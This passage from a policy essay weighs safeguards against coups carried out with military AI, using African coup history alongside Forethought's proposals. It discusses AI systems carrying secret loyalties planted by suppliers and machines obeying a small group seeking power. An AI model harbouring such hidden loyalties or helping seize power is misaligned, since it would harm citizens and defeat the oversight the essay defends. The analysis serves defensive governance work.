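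Using more suppliers could increase the danger if a small part of the force is enough to carry out a coup. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of having inserted a secret loyalty. If one supplier provides all the machines, the chance of a disloyal force is 5 percent. If four suppliers each provide a quarter, the chance that at least one quarter is disloyal is about 18.5 percent. If plotters needed three of the four quarters, their chance would be about 0.05 percent. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal machines would act against the disloyal ones, as Cameroon's other units did in 1984. This calculation extends Davidson's point about passive forces. Forethought recommends several suppliers but does not make this calculation.

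Using several suppliers also doesn't guard against a ruler whom all the machines openly obey. To address that risk, Forethought proposes that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several senior officers, and judges might be able to veto them.

The African cases support dividing authority within one force more than creating a rival force. Nkrumah gave the presidential guard its own chain of command, and the army's leaders saw this as a threat. Requiring several approvals divides authority without creating a new armed body for officers to fear. Ahidjo came closer to this in Cameroon, where his most senior officer commanded no units and answered to a civilian minister, although Ahidjo also kept a separate guard.

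Requiring human approval would slow the machines down. Hill and Gerras argue that human decisions will be too slow for future wars, and quote former US air force secretary Frank Kendall: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." A government could require approval only for deployments at home, where an hour's delay is less likely to lose a war. The machines would then need a reliable way to tell where they were and what they were being used for, and plotters would try to feed them false information.

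### Machines bound to law

Forethought also wants AI systems to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups. If this worked, it would address both dangers, because the systems would refuse to join a small group's coup and would oppose one attempted by displaced officers.

Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that law cannot restrain autonomous AI, which is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. This is a serious objection to relying on trials and penalties. It is a weaker objection to relying on AI trained to refuse illegal orders, since such a system would not be refusing out of fear.

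Both sides in a coup often claim to be acting lawfully. When Lansana seized power in Sierra Leone in 1967, he could argue that the governor-general had appointed a prime minister before the chiefs' votes were in. In 1962, Senegal's soldiers had to choose between the president and the prime minister. An AI system that followed the law would have had to resolve, within hours, questions that divided the politicians, and whoever wrote its rules would in effect have decided the dispute in advance. Rulers can also change the law first, as Moi did when he made Kenya a one-party state.

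Other people would need a way to confirm that the machines had such rules. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors can examine with physical measurements. Under one Cold War treaty, inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable test exists for what an AI system will do. Forethought recommends independent audits with access to the system's training data and inner workings, but warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

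Requiring AI systems to obey the law would also do little to reassure officers who fear for their careers, because the government could still dismiss those officers lawfully.

### Oversight by legislatures

In the United States, Congress has to authorise the Autonomous Warfare Command, and a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). According to the planning team's memo, the defence secretary could use existing powers if Congress does not legislate, which limits this check.

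The African cases offer warnings about oversight but no good test of it. When Uganda's parliament opened an inquiry into Obote in 1966, he arrested five ministers and took over all the powers of government. Nkrumah asked Ghana's parliament to authorise his militia, and the request helped convince officers that he meant to replace them. Public debate can restrain a ruler, but it can also alert officers to a threat. Replacing soldiers with AI systems in secret would avoid alerting the officers, but it would also keep everyone else from knowing whom the systems obey.

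Oversight probably works best if it starts before the AI systems are powerful. Forethought argues that safeguards are useful even if a determined leader could remove them, because many people would attempt a coup only if they came across an easy opportunity. Siaka Stevens had such an opportunity to restack Sierra Leone's army in 1968, because mutineers had already locked up its officers.

### Careers for displaced soldiers

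The replacement of Europeans in African armies is evidence that secure careers can help prevent coups by soldiers who are being replaced. British officers still commanded much of Ghana's army when Nkrumah dismissed them in 1961, yet they left without a coup. They could return to Britain, where many could expect further employment. They were also foreigners whose rebellion would have embarrassed Britain, so their careers were only one reason for their restraint.

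Officers replaced by machines would have no other army to join. A government could retrain them to operate the new weapons, as the American career paths allow, or pay for their early retirement. Either offer would help only to the extent that officers trusted it, and neither would fully compensate officers who value power more than money.

A government could also keep some human units permanently, with their own weapons and commanders outside the automated force's chain of command. Officers in those units would have less reason to fear replacement, and they could resist a small group that tried to seize power with the machines. They could also attempt a coup themselves, so the government would have to accept some risk of a coup by soldiers to limit the risk of one carried out with machines. The African evidence cannot show how large such units should be, because no African ruler had a force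 that could operate without soldiers.
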